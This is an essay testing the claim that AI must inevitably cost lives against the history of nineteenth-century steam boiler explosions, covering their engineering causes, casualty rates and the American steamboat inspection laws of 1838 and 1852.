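# Were early industrial deaths inevitable? Boiler explosions and the claim that AI must cost lives

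## What does it mean to call deaths from a new technology inevitable?

Harm fatalism is the view that a technology's deaths are an unavoidable consequence of having it. People often apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that the world kept trains and cars despite their crashes, so we should expect AI to kill some of its users and keep it too. The term is meant neutrally, since the view may be right about some technologies and wrong about others. One way to test it is to take an old technology with a long record of deaths and ask whether anyone could have prevented those deaths at the time.

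The steam boiler is the best-documented early case. A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Steam at atmospheric pressure fills roughly 1,600 times the space of the water it came from, so the pressure inside a closed vessel climbs. Early engines ran at little more than atmospheric pressure. From about 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines that ran at much higher pressures, which made them smaller, cheaper and more dangerous. A boiler explodes when it ruptures suddenly, and a large explosion could bring down a factory. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century but became rare in the twentieth, when industry was using more steam than ever.

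Steam power was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term in a 1995 paper, and their examples included the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Many people put AI in the same class. In an essay, the venture capital firm a16z ranks it at least level with electricity and microchips, and calls developing it a moral obligation. The benefits of such a technology spread so widely that almost any death toll looks small beside them, and doing without it sounds absurd. But people who worried about boilers did not have to propose doing without steam. The boiler was one part of the technology, and it could be made safer if makers used better iron and owners tested it. The question was how many explosions had to come with a given amount of steam power.

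### What people say about AI

At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, to suppose that robotaxis had lowered the overall rate of traffic deaths but that a Waymo car was directly involved in a fatal crash. Would society accept a death potentially caused by a robot? "I think that society will," Mawakana replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that people at the company talk about "when" such a crash will happen, not "whether", and that they plan for it.

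That makes two predictions, that a death will happen and that the public will tolerate it. It is not much of an excuse. The question already assumed that the roads were safer overall, and Mawakana then asked for a high safety bar and for rival companies to publish their crash data as Waymo does. A column on the news site Semafor made the opposite forecast, that Waymo "could be shut down if it is responsible for one death", although human drivers kill about a million people a year. Both forecasts are about what the public will tolerate, not whether anyone could have prevented the death.

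Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was vaguer and more sweeping on a podcast the same month. "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology," he said in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, adding that the same had happened with earlier technologies. Ben Horowitz, the firm's cofounder, added, "All the way back to fire." Altman expected society to develop some guardrails, and he did not mention deaths or say that the bad things would be worth it. Moments later, he said that most regulation probably has a lot of downside, and that only extremely superhuman models are probably worth very careful safety testing. Because he expected harm but was reluctant to restrict today's models, his remarks come closer to harm fatalism than anything Mawakana said, although listeners have to infer the connection between the two views.

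OpenAI's written position is more careful. In 2019 the company held back a language model called GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects AI to improve in a continuous series of steps, and it argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company also expects some disruptive effects to be "inseparable from progress" and says that others "may be unavoidable", but it does not say that deaths are among them. OpenAI is not arguing for unrestricted release, since it also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize and that it may limit some systems to trusted users.

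Other speakers ask for a sense of proportion. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, attacked ChatGPT over deaths among its users. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Altman replied that almost a billion people use the product, that some of them may be in very fragile mental states, and that "apparently more than 50 people" had died in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. TechRadar also quoted him as saying that guardrails must protect vulnerable users while still letting all users benefit. Altman was partly asking for proportion and partly accusing Musk in return. He also promised to keep trying to get it right, which suggests that he does not consider the deaths unavoidable.

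Coker (2026), in *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)*, a personal blog post, makes the plea more openly. Coker compares the 16 entries on Wikipedia's worldwide list of deaths linked to chatbots with 308 homicide victims in Australia in a single year, and notes that Australia's car deaths were more than three times the number of homicides. Coker criticises where journalists and lawmakers direct their attention, but calls the chatbot deaths tragedies that society should try to prevent.

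A last group expects deaths to have some political effect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has repeated a private remark by the head of an AI company, whom he does not name. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Gardels) reports that the executive expects no government action until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, and regards that as the best case, because the alternative is a bigger catastrophe later. Russell told the same story to NDTV in February 2026, but the remark remains second-hand. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has said something similar on the record. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports his forecast that an AI attack on energy systems will come "either later this year or next year" and may make people pay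 attention. Hinton has in mind a long power failure from which the world could recover.

None of these people says outright that some must die for the rest to have AI. Explicit statements of this view seem to be rarer than remarks that rely on it, and those remarks rely on it in different ways.

### Four things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls a technology's deaths inevitable may be making any of four claims. Short names will keep them apart.

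1. Occurrence: some deaths will occur.
2. Ignorance: with the knowledge of the time, nobody could have prevented this many.
3. Cost: people could have prevented them, but only at a cost greater than the benefit.
4. Inaction: people could have prevented them at a bearable cost, but societies do not act until people die.

The occurrence claim is nearly always true because small risks accumulate over many uses. If each use of a product carries a small independent chance *p* of killing someone, the chance of at least one death in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of at least one death is about 63% after a billion uses and above 99.99% after ten billion. Only a technology that had been used heavily for a long time without killing anyone would refute the claim, and even ladders and bathtubs have killed people.

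The claim that a new technology will inevitably cause some deaths settles little, because it is true whether one person dies or a million do. A government that accepts it still has to make every decision about safety, and Mawakana's "when" is best understood as a reason to prepare. The mistake is to get a listener to agree that some deaths will occur, and then argue as if they had agreed that the actual number was inevitable.

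The ignorance claim is much stronger, and dated documents can refute it if they show that somebody knew of a workable remedy before the deaths in question and that the people in a position to use it could have learned of it. The evidence would be better still if it showed that owners of the same equipment in the same years used the remedy and lost fewer people. The remedy doesn't have to come from a complete theory of the failure. An engineer can find a weak boiler by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure above its working level (a hydrostatic test), without being able to explain why it is weak.

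OpenAI's case for learning from release belongs here, because if a failure appears only in ordinary use, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm to its first victims. That excuse soon weakens, since by the tenth failure of the same kind, the developer either knew about the problem or had not been keeping records. Ignorance is also sometimes a choice, because what people know at a given time depends on which experiments someone funded.

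Testing the cost claim requires accounting as well as documentary evidence. It means weighing the price of the safeguard, and any use of the technology it prevents or delays, against the deaths, injuries, wrecked buildings and lost working days it averts. The comparison has to be between the technology with the safeguard and the technology without it, because hardly anyone was asking whether to have steam at all. Evidence that ordinary firms bought the safeguard and stayed in business would count heavily against the claim. So would evidence that they declined it because the losses fell on other people. A boat owner may save money on a thin boiler while the passengers bear most of the danger, so the owner's refusal to buy the safeguard doesn't show whether the saving was worth it overall.

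One version of the claim that preventing deaths from AI would sacrifice too much deserves to be taken seriously. If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, a rule that delays them leads to deaths they would have prevented, and those deaths should count when judging the rule. In his remark about guardrails, Altman similarly weighed the benefit to all users against the protection of a few. Whether his argument holds depends on quantities he did not give, mainly how much benefit a tighter guardrail would remove.

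Of the four claims, the inaction claim is the closest to the critic's position. On this view, people knew enough and could afford to act, but politics prevented them. *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, combines this claim with a call for regulation. It argues that major disasters have historically had to happen before regulation followed, citing the 1905 boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Massachusetts, but also that accidents are preventable when experts examine them openly. Refuting the inaction claim would require cases in which governments, companies or insurers introduced effective safeguards before anyone died. Such cases are easy to miss because no disaster drew attention to them. Believing the claim also carries some danger, since a government that expects to act only after a catastrophe has a reason not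 to try sooner.

At most one of the claims about ignorance, cost and inaction can explain any one death, but all three may apply to different deaths over a century. Ignorance might explain an explosion in 1815, and inaction a nearly identical one in 1850, so we can't judge whether boiler deaths were inevitable without specifying when they happened.

### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Philosophers of history use the word "inevitable" more precisely. In *Historical Contingency* (1997), Yemima Ben-Menahem treats necessity and contingency as matters of degree. An outcome is necessary to the extent that changes in earlier conditions and events would not have affected it, and contingent to the extent that small changes would have produced a different outcome. On this view, an inevitable outcome is one that would have happened despite most such changes.

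Inevitability in Ben-Menahem's sense differs from determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix every event. A marble rolled into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started, whereas a marble balanced on a ridge can fall to either side depending on a slight puff of air. The same laws of motion govern both marbles, but only the first marble's outcome is inevitable. Showing that an explosion had causes therefore shows very little about whether it had to happen.

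Whether deaths seem inevitable also depends on how the outcome is described. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, a blog post from June 2025, the software engineer Goedecke notes that the first public passenger locomotive entered service in 1825. The first mass-casualty railway disaster followed seventeen years later, in 1842, when a train bound for Paris derailed and at least fifty passengers died in the fire. Aviation had its first disaster after eleven years, and twelve people died. Goedecke expects something similar from AI and suspects that "the real lessons have to be learned the hard way". The dates make it plausible that some serious railway accident would happen by the middle of the century, but they do not show that the death toll of 1842 was inevitable. Railway staff had locked the carriage doors from the outside, as was the custom, and many of the passengers would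 probably have escaped if the doors had been left unlocked.

To judge whether the deaths were inevitable, we should imagine changes that people at the time could have made, such as passing an inspection law ten years sooner or having an insurer insist on seeing the boiler. If deaths would have dropped sharply under several such changes, they were not inevitable. Giving the engineers of 1820 the steel of 1950 would also prevent many explosions, but it wouldn't show that people in 1820 could have prevented them. Historians can't test these changes directly, so they compare one country with another, or inspected boilers with the rest. Each comparison can mislead. For example, careful owners may be more likely to sign up for inspection, and their boilers would have exploded less often anyway (a selection effect).

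### Counts and rates

All such comparisons depend on the difference between a count and a rate. A count is the number of deaths or accidents. A harm rate divides that number by exposure, the amount of the technology in use, such as the number of boilers or miles travelled.

Suppose a country has 1,000 boilers in 1850 and 10 explode that year. In 1880 it has 20,000 boilers and 40 explode. The rate has fallen from 100 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 20, though newspaper readers would think boilers had become more dangerous because the number of explosions has quadrupled. At the old rate there would have been 200 explosions in 1880, so whatever lowered the rate prevented 160.

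Even though the rate fell, some of the remaining 40 explosions may have been avoidable. Suppose a neighbouring country, with boilers of the same type and age doing the same work, had 5 explosions per 10,000 in 1880. At that rate, the first country would have had 10 explosions instead of 40. A harm fatalist has to explain why the other 30 could not have been prevented.

How far the rate falls also depends on the measure of exposure. If the rate per boiler fell to a fifth between 1850 and 1880 while each boiler's running hours doubled, the rate per hour of operation fell to a tenth. The first rate matters to a worker who stands beside one boiler all year, and the second to someone asking how many people die in producing a given amount of steam.

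Comparisons between AI and cars often lack a common measure of exposure. Altman gave one for his own product, almost a billion users, but none for Tesla's Autopilot, where the natural measure would be miles driven. Even with both figures, deaths per user and deaths per mile can't be compared directly. Coker's comparison of chatbot deaths with Australian homicides also relies mostly on counts rather than rates, and a Wikipedia list can include only deaths that someone has linked to a chatbot and reported.

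Coker does use rates when discussing child suicide, and they are more informative. American children die by suicide at a rate of 2.3 per 100,000 a year in July, when schools are closed, while the rate on Mondays in January or November is equivalent to 3.9. Both rates use the same unit and cover much the same children, but under different conditions. This suggests that the higher rate is not a fixed fact about childhood, though it does not prove that school accounts for the gap.

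## Why did steam boilers explode, and when was the cause understood?

A boiler explodes when some part of it is too weak for the pressure inside. Engineers gave this explanation in the 1810s and again late in the century, but for decades in between many of them believed in a more mysterious cause. This confusion is the best evidence for the ignorance claim, although people had recommended workable remedies by 1817.

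### The force in hot water

Most of a boiler's destructive energy is in the water, not in the steam above it. Water under pressure boils at a higher temperature, about 307°F at 60 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, compared with 212°F at atmospheric pressure. If the shell tears open, the pressure drops and the water is suddenly far above its boiling point. About a tenth of it turns to steam almost at once, and that steam takes up about 160 times as much space as all the water did. The new steam keeps pushing on the torn plates, as burning powder keeps pushing a ball along a gun barrel.

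Marten, chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers in the English Midlands, estimated in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) that each cubic foot of water at 60 psi had the explosive effect of one pound of gunpowder. The typical boiler on Mississippi and Ohio steamboats was 32 feet long and 42 inches across, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Half full, it would have held about 150 cubic feet of water, equivalent to 150 pounds of gunpowder even at 60 psi, and a boat could carry seven of these boilers side by side. When two boilers of the steamboat Knoxville exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, the boat's iron safe flew over two other boats and hit a third, according to a captain's account in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008).

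### How much pressure the iron could bear

The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler follows from a short argument. Imagine slicing the cylinder in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter times the length. Two strips of iron hold them together, one along each edge, and the area of each is the thickness of the plate times the length. Dividing the force by the area, the length cancels out:

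stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

The river boiler was 42 inches across, with a radius of 21 inches, and was made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 110 psi, the stress on its lengthwise seams is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi. The stress on the seams that run around the boiler is half as much, which helps to explain why boilers of this shape usually opened first along a lengthwise seam.

Whether 9,240 psi is safe depends on the iron and even more on the seams, because every rivet hole removes metal. Nineteenth-century engineers conventionally put the breaking strength of sound wrought-iron plate at around 50,000 psi and allowed 56% of that, or 28,000 psi, for a seam with a single row of rivets. With those values, the boiler would burst at about 333 psi, giving it a safety factor (bursting pressure divided by working pressure) of 3.

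River engineers seldom left such a wide safety margin. Bernhardt found that in the early 1850s they usually ran boilers at 175 to 200 psi. At 200 psi, the stress in the same boiler is 16,800 psi and the safety factor falls to about 1.7. If rust then halves the thickness along a seam, the bursting pressure drops to about 167 psi. That is below the usual working pressure, so the boiler fails in ordinary use, without anything going wrong with the steam.

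The formula applies only to parts that the steam stretches. Many boilers also had flues, wide tubes that carried hot gas through the water, and the pressure squeezed these from outside. A long tube that is slightly out of round can collapse at a stress the same iron would easily withstand in tension, because the tube becomes easier to flatten as it flattens.

### How boilers became too weak

As long as water covers a flue, boiling carries the heat away and keeps the iron close to the water's temperature. An uncovered flue can glow red and soften until the normal pressure crushes it. According to Bernhardt, the water above the flues was usually one inch deep in a steamboat boiler, compared with six or seven inches in low-pressure boilers and about fourteen in a locomotive. The steamboat's pumps ran off the main engine, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires going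 to have steam ready for departure. Passengers crowding to one side could also tilt the boat, draining water from the highest boiler into the others. Langlois and colleagues note that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

Iron could also overheat in a full boiler, because muddy or hard water left a crust that kept the water off the plate. At Dudley in 1864, a boiler that had gone six weeks without cleaning had three inches of crust on the bottom. The half-inch plate beneath had stretched until it was about a sixteenth of an inch thick before it gave way.

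Marten thought corrosion was the danger most to be feared, because no one could restore a plate's lost thickness. The brickwork around a boiler often hid the corrosion, but sometimes it was visible. At Aberaman in Wales, the owners of two boilers began feeding them water from iron mines. People saw the plates pitting for years afterward but judged the damage too slight to matter. Both boilers exploded together in 1864.

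Cracks along the seams were harder to find. Makers joined plates by overlapping the edges and riveting them, which left the shell not quite circular at the joint. The shell bent towards a true circle when the pressure rose and sprang back when it fell. Over the years this bending opened a narrow groove, where the plate rusted faster. A locomotive that blew up at Nottingham on New Year's Day 1866 had such a groove along a seam. The boiler had been examined and tested shortly before, but nobody found the groove.

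Safety valves were supposed to let out steam before the pressure became dangerous. The common type had a lever with a weight on it, so anyone who wanted more pressure could add weight. In one of Marten's cases, the attendants fastened three bricks to the lever to have plenty of steam by morning. In another, somebody had held the valve shut with a nail. Neglected gauges were also unreliable. One on a boat at Gravesend showed 24 psi when the real pressure was 80.

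### Good advice in 1817

In 1815 a cast-iron boiler exploded in London, killing many people. It was working at high pressure, and one side of the casting was too thin. In 1817 a parliamentary committee took evidence on steamboats. According to Marten, it recommended that makers use wrought iron instead of cast iron or copper, that every boiler be inspected and tested, and that each have two safety valves set to open at a third of the pressure it had withstood in the test. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel in Philadelphia proposed the same year that boilers have two safety valves, one locked against tampering, and undergo tests like those for gun barrels.

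This advice did not depend on a correct theory of steam, but it had gaps. Marten knew of old boilers that had passed a water test at double their working pressure while dangerously corroded. A boiler at Durham that worked at 30 psi exploded six months after passing a test at 69 psi. A test showed only whether a boiler could hold the pressure that day, so inspections had to be repeated, and the inspector had to get inside the boiler and flues.

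People then came to understand the cause less well. According to Marten, early explosions were so obviously due to bad boilers that no one looked for another cause. High-pressure boilers were stronger, and they did so much damage when they failed that many people felt ordinary steam could not be responsible. Some proposed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which exploded. Others blamed electricity. A more plausible theory was that water thrown against hot metal or into overheated steam flashed into more steam than any valve could release.

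### The Franklin Institute bursts some boilers

In February 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. The Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia for the mechanical arts, had already appointed a committee on boiler explosions, but it had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about this in a newspaper and offered to pay. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed. Invention & Technology calls this the first time the federal government had advanced funds for private research.

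The work ran from 1831 to 1836. Bache's group built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and an iron one a foot across and three feet long in a brick furnace, with thermometers and gauges. They also took boilers to an abandoned quarry outside the city and deliberately burst them. When the group raised the pressure slowly, the boiler exploded just as violently, although Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

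The experimenters also disproved the gas theory by showing that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. They then tested the flash theory by injecting water into a boiler full of hot, dry steam. The pressure fell, and it fell further as they injected more water, because the water took heat from the steam.

The Institute had refuted the idea that injected water flashed in hot steam, but it gave some support to the idea that water flashed on hot metal. Another member, Walter Johnson, dropped red-hot iron into water and found that about nine pounds of iron made one pound of steam. Bernhardt reports Johnson's calculation that this could produce 906 psi in a typical boiler when a tilted boat righted itself and water ran back over glowing flues. Marten later doubted even this. He pointed out that feed water entered near the bottom and crept up the sides, and that experimenters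 had more than once pumped cold water into red-hot boilers without an explosion. He thought the softened iron would fail before the water reached it.

Johnson also led a study of the strength of boiler metals, including their strength when hot, which took until 1837. It was the Institute's most directly useful work for boilermakers. Bache was more interested in temperature than in pressure, and he wanted an alarm triggered by an alloy that melted when the boiler grew too hot. The steamboat owner and engineer William Redfield preferred stronger boilers and qualified people to run them, and Bernhardt thinks Redfield understood the problem better. Hundreds of boats carried a version of the alarm by the inventor Cadwallader Evans in the 1850s, but engineers hated it and it was gone by the early 1860s.

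### From 500 copies to 10,000

The Institute sent its findings to Congress in 1836 and printed them in its journal. There were another 500 copies, but Langlois and colleagues write that few people on the rivers knew of the report. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, made another study and included long abstracts of the Institute's report. Burke's report came out in 1849 in 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues suggest that from 1849 a wider public could understand why boilers exploded and how to build and maintain them.

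Even after explanations were in print, some engineers and juries did not make use of them. On the day the Knoxville exploded, a boy came aboard selling a pamphlet by Evans on the causes of explosions. The boat's engineer told him that he understood his business and had no use for such books. The story comes from the captain of a neighbouring boat, who admired Evans's alarm and wanted Congress to require it, so he had a reason to embellish. British juries were not much better informed. In 1866, thirty years after the Institute's report, a Leicester jury accepted the gas theory for a boiler whose shell, according to Marten, had been too weak around the manhole.

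False theories did practical harm. Marten complained of owners who thought a good boiler could never explode unless the attendant let the water run low. An owner who believed this would see no reason to look for rust, and would blame the attendant for an explosion. Marten wrote that people often condemned boiler attendants "almost unheard".

### Pumps, gauges and better plates

The main remedy for low water on steamboats was a feed pump with its own small engine, so it worked even while the boat lay at the dock. Boatmen called it the doctor because it cured the boiler's ills. Langlois and colleagues date its widespread adoption to the years just before 1852. But engineers were complaining about interrupted water supply in the early 1820s, and by the 1830s an independent pump was already, in Bernhardt's words, "a prime strategy for achieving safety". As a stopgap, crews could keep the paddle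 wheels turning slowly at the landing.

The delay in adopting the glass water gauge is easier to justify. Engineers used to judge the water level by opening taps at different heights to see whether water or steam came out, a method the Institute found inadequate. A glass tube shows the level directly, but steam clouded ordinary glass, so tubes became practical only around 1850, when makers developed a glass without alkali. At about the same time, wrought iron replaced cast iron for the ends of river boilers, once makers had learned to shape it. The London committee, however, had recommended wrought-iron boilers in 1817.

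Flue collapses are the clearest example of explosions caused by a lack of knowledge. Iron rings around a long tube stop it from flattening, and William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, published the decisive experiments on collapsing tubes in 1858. Before then, an owner could reasonably believe that a thick tube was a strong one, but afterwards that belief was harder to excuse. Marten described rows of boilers in which one flue after another collapsed because they had no rings, while the owners still thought rings unnecessary.

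Better materials came later still. Mild steel, which is more uniform than wrought iron, took over in new boilers during the 1880s. Makers also began drilling rivet holes through both plates together. They had previously punched the holes in each plate separately and, when the holes did not line up, forced them into place with a tapered tool, which strained the metal before the boiler was even used. Nobody could have expected makers to use these improvements in 1840, but boilers could be safe without them. Marten knew of iron boilers still at work, apparently in good order, after fifty or sixty years.

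### What Marten found in the wreckage

By 1866 Marten had collected records of 1,046 boiler explosions, British and foreign, which had killed 4,076 people. He then recorded 219 more in Britain over the four years to June 1870, which killed 315. The causes of the British explosions can be compared across the two periods.

| Cause | British explosions to June 1866 | June 1866 to June 1870 |
|---|---|---|
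| Worn, corroded or burnt plates | 92 | 89 |
| Bad construction, weak flues, lack of repair | 136 | 69 |
| Too much pressure, overloaded valves | 132 | 25 |
| Low water, scale or mud | 106 | 28 |
| Lightning, fire and other outside causes | 6 | 2 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 247 | 6 |
| Total | 719 | 219 |

The share of explosions with an uncertain cause fell sharply, from 34% to 3%. Among explosions with a known cause, the share due to worn or corroded plates doubled, from about 19% to 42%, while the shares due to low water and excess pressure both fell. Part of the change is probably due to better diagnosis, so these figures don't show that attendants became more careful or that boilers corroded more. Marten thought many of the causes given for older explosions were incorrect, and people who had not examined the plates most often guessed low water. His collection is also incomplete,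 especially for early explosions at remote collieries, which attracted little notice.

Marten sorted the same 219 explosions by who might have prevented them. He traced 95 to faults of construction or repair and 54 to faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. Another 62, which killed 105 people, came from faults that only a periodic examination would detect. He believed such examinations would have caught nearly all the faults in the first two groups as well. His employer sold boiler inspections, so he had an interest in saying so, but the descriptions of individual wrecks support his claim, at least for corrosion. At Grindleton in 1871, damp brickwork had corroded a three-year-old boiler "to a knife edge".

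It took experiments to learn why boilers explode, but to learn the state of a particular boiler, a man had to crawl through its flues with a lamp and a hammer, and the flues had to be wide enough to let him in. Marten concluded that explosions generally came from a defect that somebody could have remedied "if it had been known to exist". *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook from later in the century, reached the same view from the experience of insurers in Britain and America, and attributed explosions entirely to "a want of sufficient strength to withstand the pressure".

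### How many died after the cause was known

The best figures for dividing the deaths by date cover the western rivers of the United States. Langlois and colleagues give yearly death rates from boiler explosions and estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying the two gives the number of deaths.

| Years | State of knowledge | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
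| 1825–36 | Tests and second safety valves already recommended; causes in dispute | about 550 | about 0.23 |
| 1837–49 | The Institute's findings in print but little read | 1,324 | 0.11 |
| 1850–60 | The Patent Commissioner's report in circulation | 1,222 | 0.05 |

The first total is approximate because the mileage printed for 1830 is the same as for 1828, apparently by mistake. All of these deaths came after 1817, about four-fifths came after the Institute had reported, and about two-fifths came after 1849.

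That is hard to reconcile with the claim that ignorance explains all the deaths. Some of the later deaths may still not have been preventable with what people knew, since some boilers had hidden cracks and others had flues that everybody thought strong enough. People did not ignore the problem, either. The rate more than halved from each period to the next, but the number of deaths stayed high because traffic grew about tenfold between the first period and the last. Possible reasons for the falling rate include better pumps and gauges and the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852.

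### Did engineering outrun its science?

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson has made the strongest case that missing knowledge mattered. Her 1992 paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), compares high-pressure steam engines with computer software. She argues that engineers quickly learned a great deal about how steam acts in an engine's cylinder but understood little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion affects it or why it explodes. The safety valve and the fusible plug, a piece of soft metal meant to melt when the boiler overheated, failed to stop the explosions because their designers did not fully understand what they were guarding against. Leveson saw the same gap in software, where people were inventing tools faster than they tested them.

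Much of this fits the record. The histories of flues and of the grooves along lapped seams follow her pattern closely. The fusible plug is another good example. It took an experiment for the Institute to discover that steam pressure could squeeze out part of the alloy, leaving a plug that no longer melted at the right temperature. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube to prevent this.

Leveson writes that the dynamics of steam generation were not understood until well after the middle of the nineteenth century. Safety did not depend on that understanding. Langlois and colleagues note that rivermen already knew low water in the boiler was linked to explosions, although they could not explain why. This knowledge was enough to justify a second pump. People in 1817 also had the idea that boilers burst when they are too weak, which was enough to justify thicker plates, a lower working pressure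 and a locked safety valve.

Leveson's paper offers a second explanation that has little to do with science. Designers assumed that owners and operators would behave sensibly, but operators were poorly trained and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Steamboat engineers knew what the safety valve was for, but they sometimes needed extra steam to get a boat through a strong current, and Bernhardt found that they habitually disabled the valve.

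## Did the American steamboat laws reduce explosions?

Better science alone would not have stopped engineers from disabling their safety valves. Congress passed three laws to make steamboats safer, in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The first may have done little, though the evidence is less clear than it appears in most accounts. The second probably prevented more than half of the explosions that would otherwise have happened on the western rivers over the next eight years. Nobody seems to have compiled comparable figures for the third.

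The 1852 law is a useful test of whether early industrial deaths were inevitable because it changed the rules quickly while the technology stayed much the same. Most of the boats running in 1853 had also been running in 1852, on the same rivers and with the same kind of boiler. If explosions fell sharply between those two years because of the law, many of the earlier explosions could have been prevented.

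### The five-dollar certificate

The steamboat Moselle was known as the fastest boat on the western rivers. In April 1838 a rival had nearly matched its speed, and the Moselle's captain wanted to show Cincinnati that his boat was still faster. According to White's history thesis, *Blood and Steam* (2019), one man got off before departure to protest the lack of care for safety. Moments after the boat left the landing, all four boilers exploded. White counts 81 dead, while other accounts give about 150 dead or missing.

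In July, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected every six months. A federal district judge appointed inspectors when an owner or captain applied, and the owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The Act did not require him to test them, and it set no limit on pressure.

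These arrangements gave inspectors little reason to be strict. Langlois and colleagues note that the fee was an inspector's only income from the work, and that inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. Good inspectors were also hard to find. The Act barred anyone with a stake in making engines or boilers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, points out that this excluded many of the people who understood them, and that the judges who chose the inspectors were not experts either.

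The rest of the Act relied mainly on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor for manslaughter. In a lawsuit over a burst boiler, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence, so the owner had to prove he had been careful. This should have helped injured passengers, who could hardly know how the crew had treated the boiler. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

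Opponents of regulation thought such threats unnecessary because owners already risked losing their boats, and crews risked being killed. A congressional committee that reviewed the 1838 law replied that steamboats were generally owned by groups of people who ran the business through agents. An owner who held a small share in a boat and lived far from the river had little reason to watch its engineer closely.

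### A government inspectorate

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed law, which took effect on the western rivers on January 1, 1853. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year. Each listed port also had one inspector for hulls and one for boilers, chosen by the local customs chief, the district judge and the supervising inspector, with the Treasury Secretary's approval. An inspector who took any extra payment lost his job.

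The 1852 Act charged owners $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, so Langlois and colleagues are only partly right that the government took over paying for inspections from the owners. The owners' fees went to the customs house, so an inspector who failed a boat no longer risked losing a customer.

| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels covered | Steamboats carrying goods or passengers | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs, towboats and small canal boats | Steam vessels generally |
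| Who chose local inspectors | District judge | Customs chief, district judge and supervising inspector | The same three, but the supervising inspector had to agree |
| Who paid them | The owner, per inspection | The government, $200 to $2,000 a year | The government |
| Boiler test | None specified | Yearly hydrostatic test, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers | Yearly hydrostatic test |
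| Control of pressure | Open the safety valve at stops | 110 psi for a standard new boiler, others in proportion | Recording gauges the crew could not reach |
| Licenses | None | Engineers and pilots | Captains and chief mates as well |

To prevent low water, the 1852 Act also required boats to have a reliable water supply whether or not they were moving, and to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, where one inch had been usual. An engineer who let it fall below three inches faced a $100 fine, and prison if the boiler then exploded. Inspectors could lock one safety valve so that the crew couldn't get at it. Anyone who overloaded a valve risked a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison. Manufacturers had to stamp their boiler iron with their name and its quality.

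Engineers now needed a one-year license, which inspectors could revoke. They would also lose it if they didn't point out defects to the inspectors. Steamboat owners lobbied for licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that it moved some of the cost of training and selection onto the government and the engineers. It may also have protected owners who hired good engineers from competitors who hired cheap ones. Engineers had their own reasons to want licensing. In the early 1840s, as Bernhardt recounts, engineers in Cincinnati complained that untrained men were driving down wages and pushing good engineers out of the trade.

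In return, according to Langlois and colleagues, Congress agreed to the owners' request to drop the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence. The 1852 Act does not mention the rule by name, and repeals only the parts of earlier laws that conflict with the Act. It did make owners liable for the full damage to passengers when the cause was a known defect or a breach of the Act.

### How strict was the test?

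The 110 psi limit applied to a new boiler of the typical river size, with sound quarter-inch plates, and gave it a safety factor of about 3. The yearly test used 165 psi, about half such a boiler's bursting pressure, so it would break only a boiler that had lost more than about half its strength.

A boiler that barely passed the test at 165 psi still had a safety factor of 1.5 if the crew kept to 110 psi, but many crews did not. Bernhardt found that 175 to 200 psi had been usual, and that after 1852 inspectors were satisfied if they could hold engineers to 170, which is still above the test pressure. On paper the law cut the usual pressure by around 40%, but in practice the cut may have been closer to 10%.

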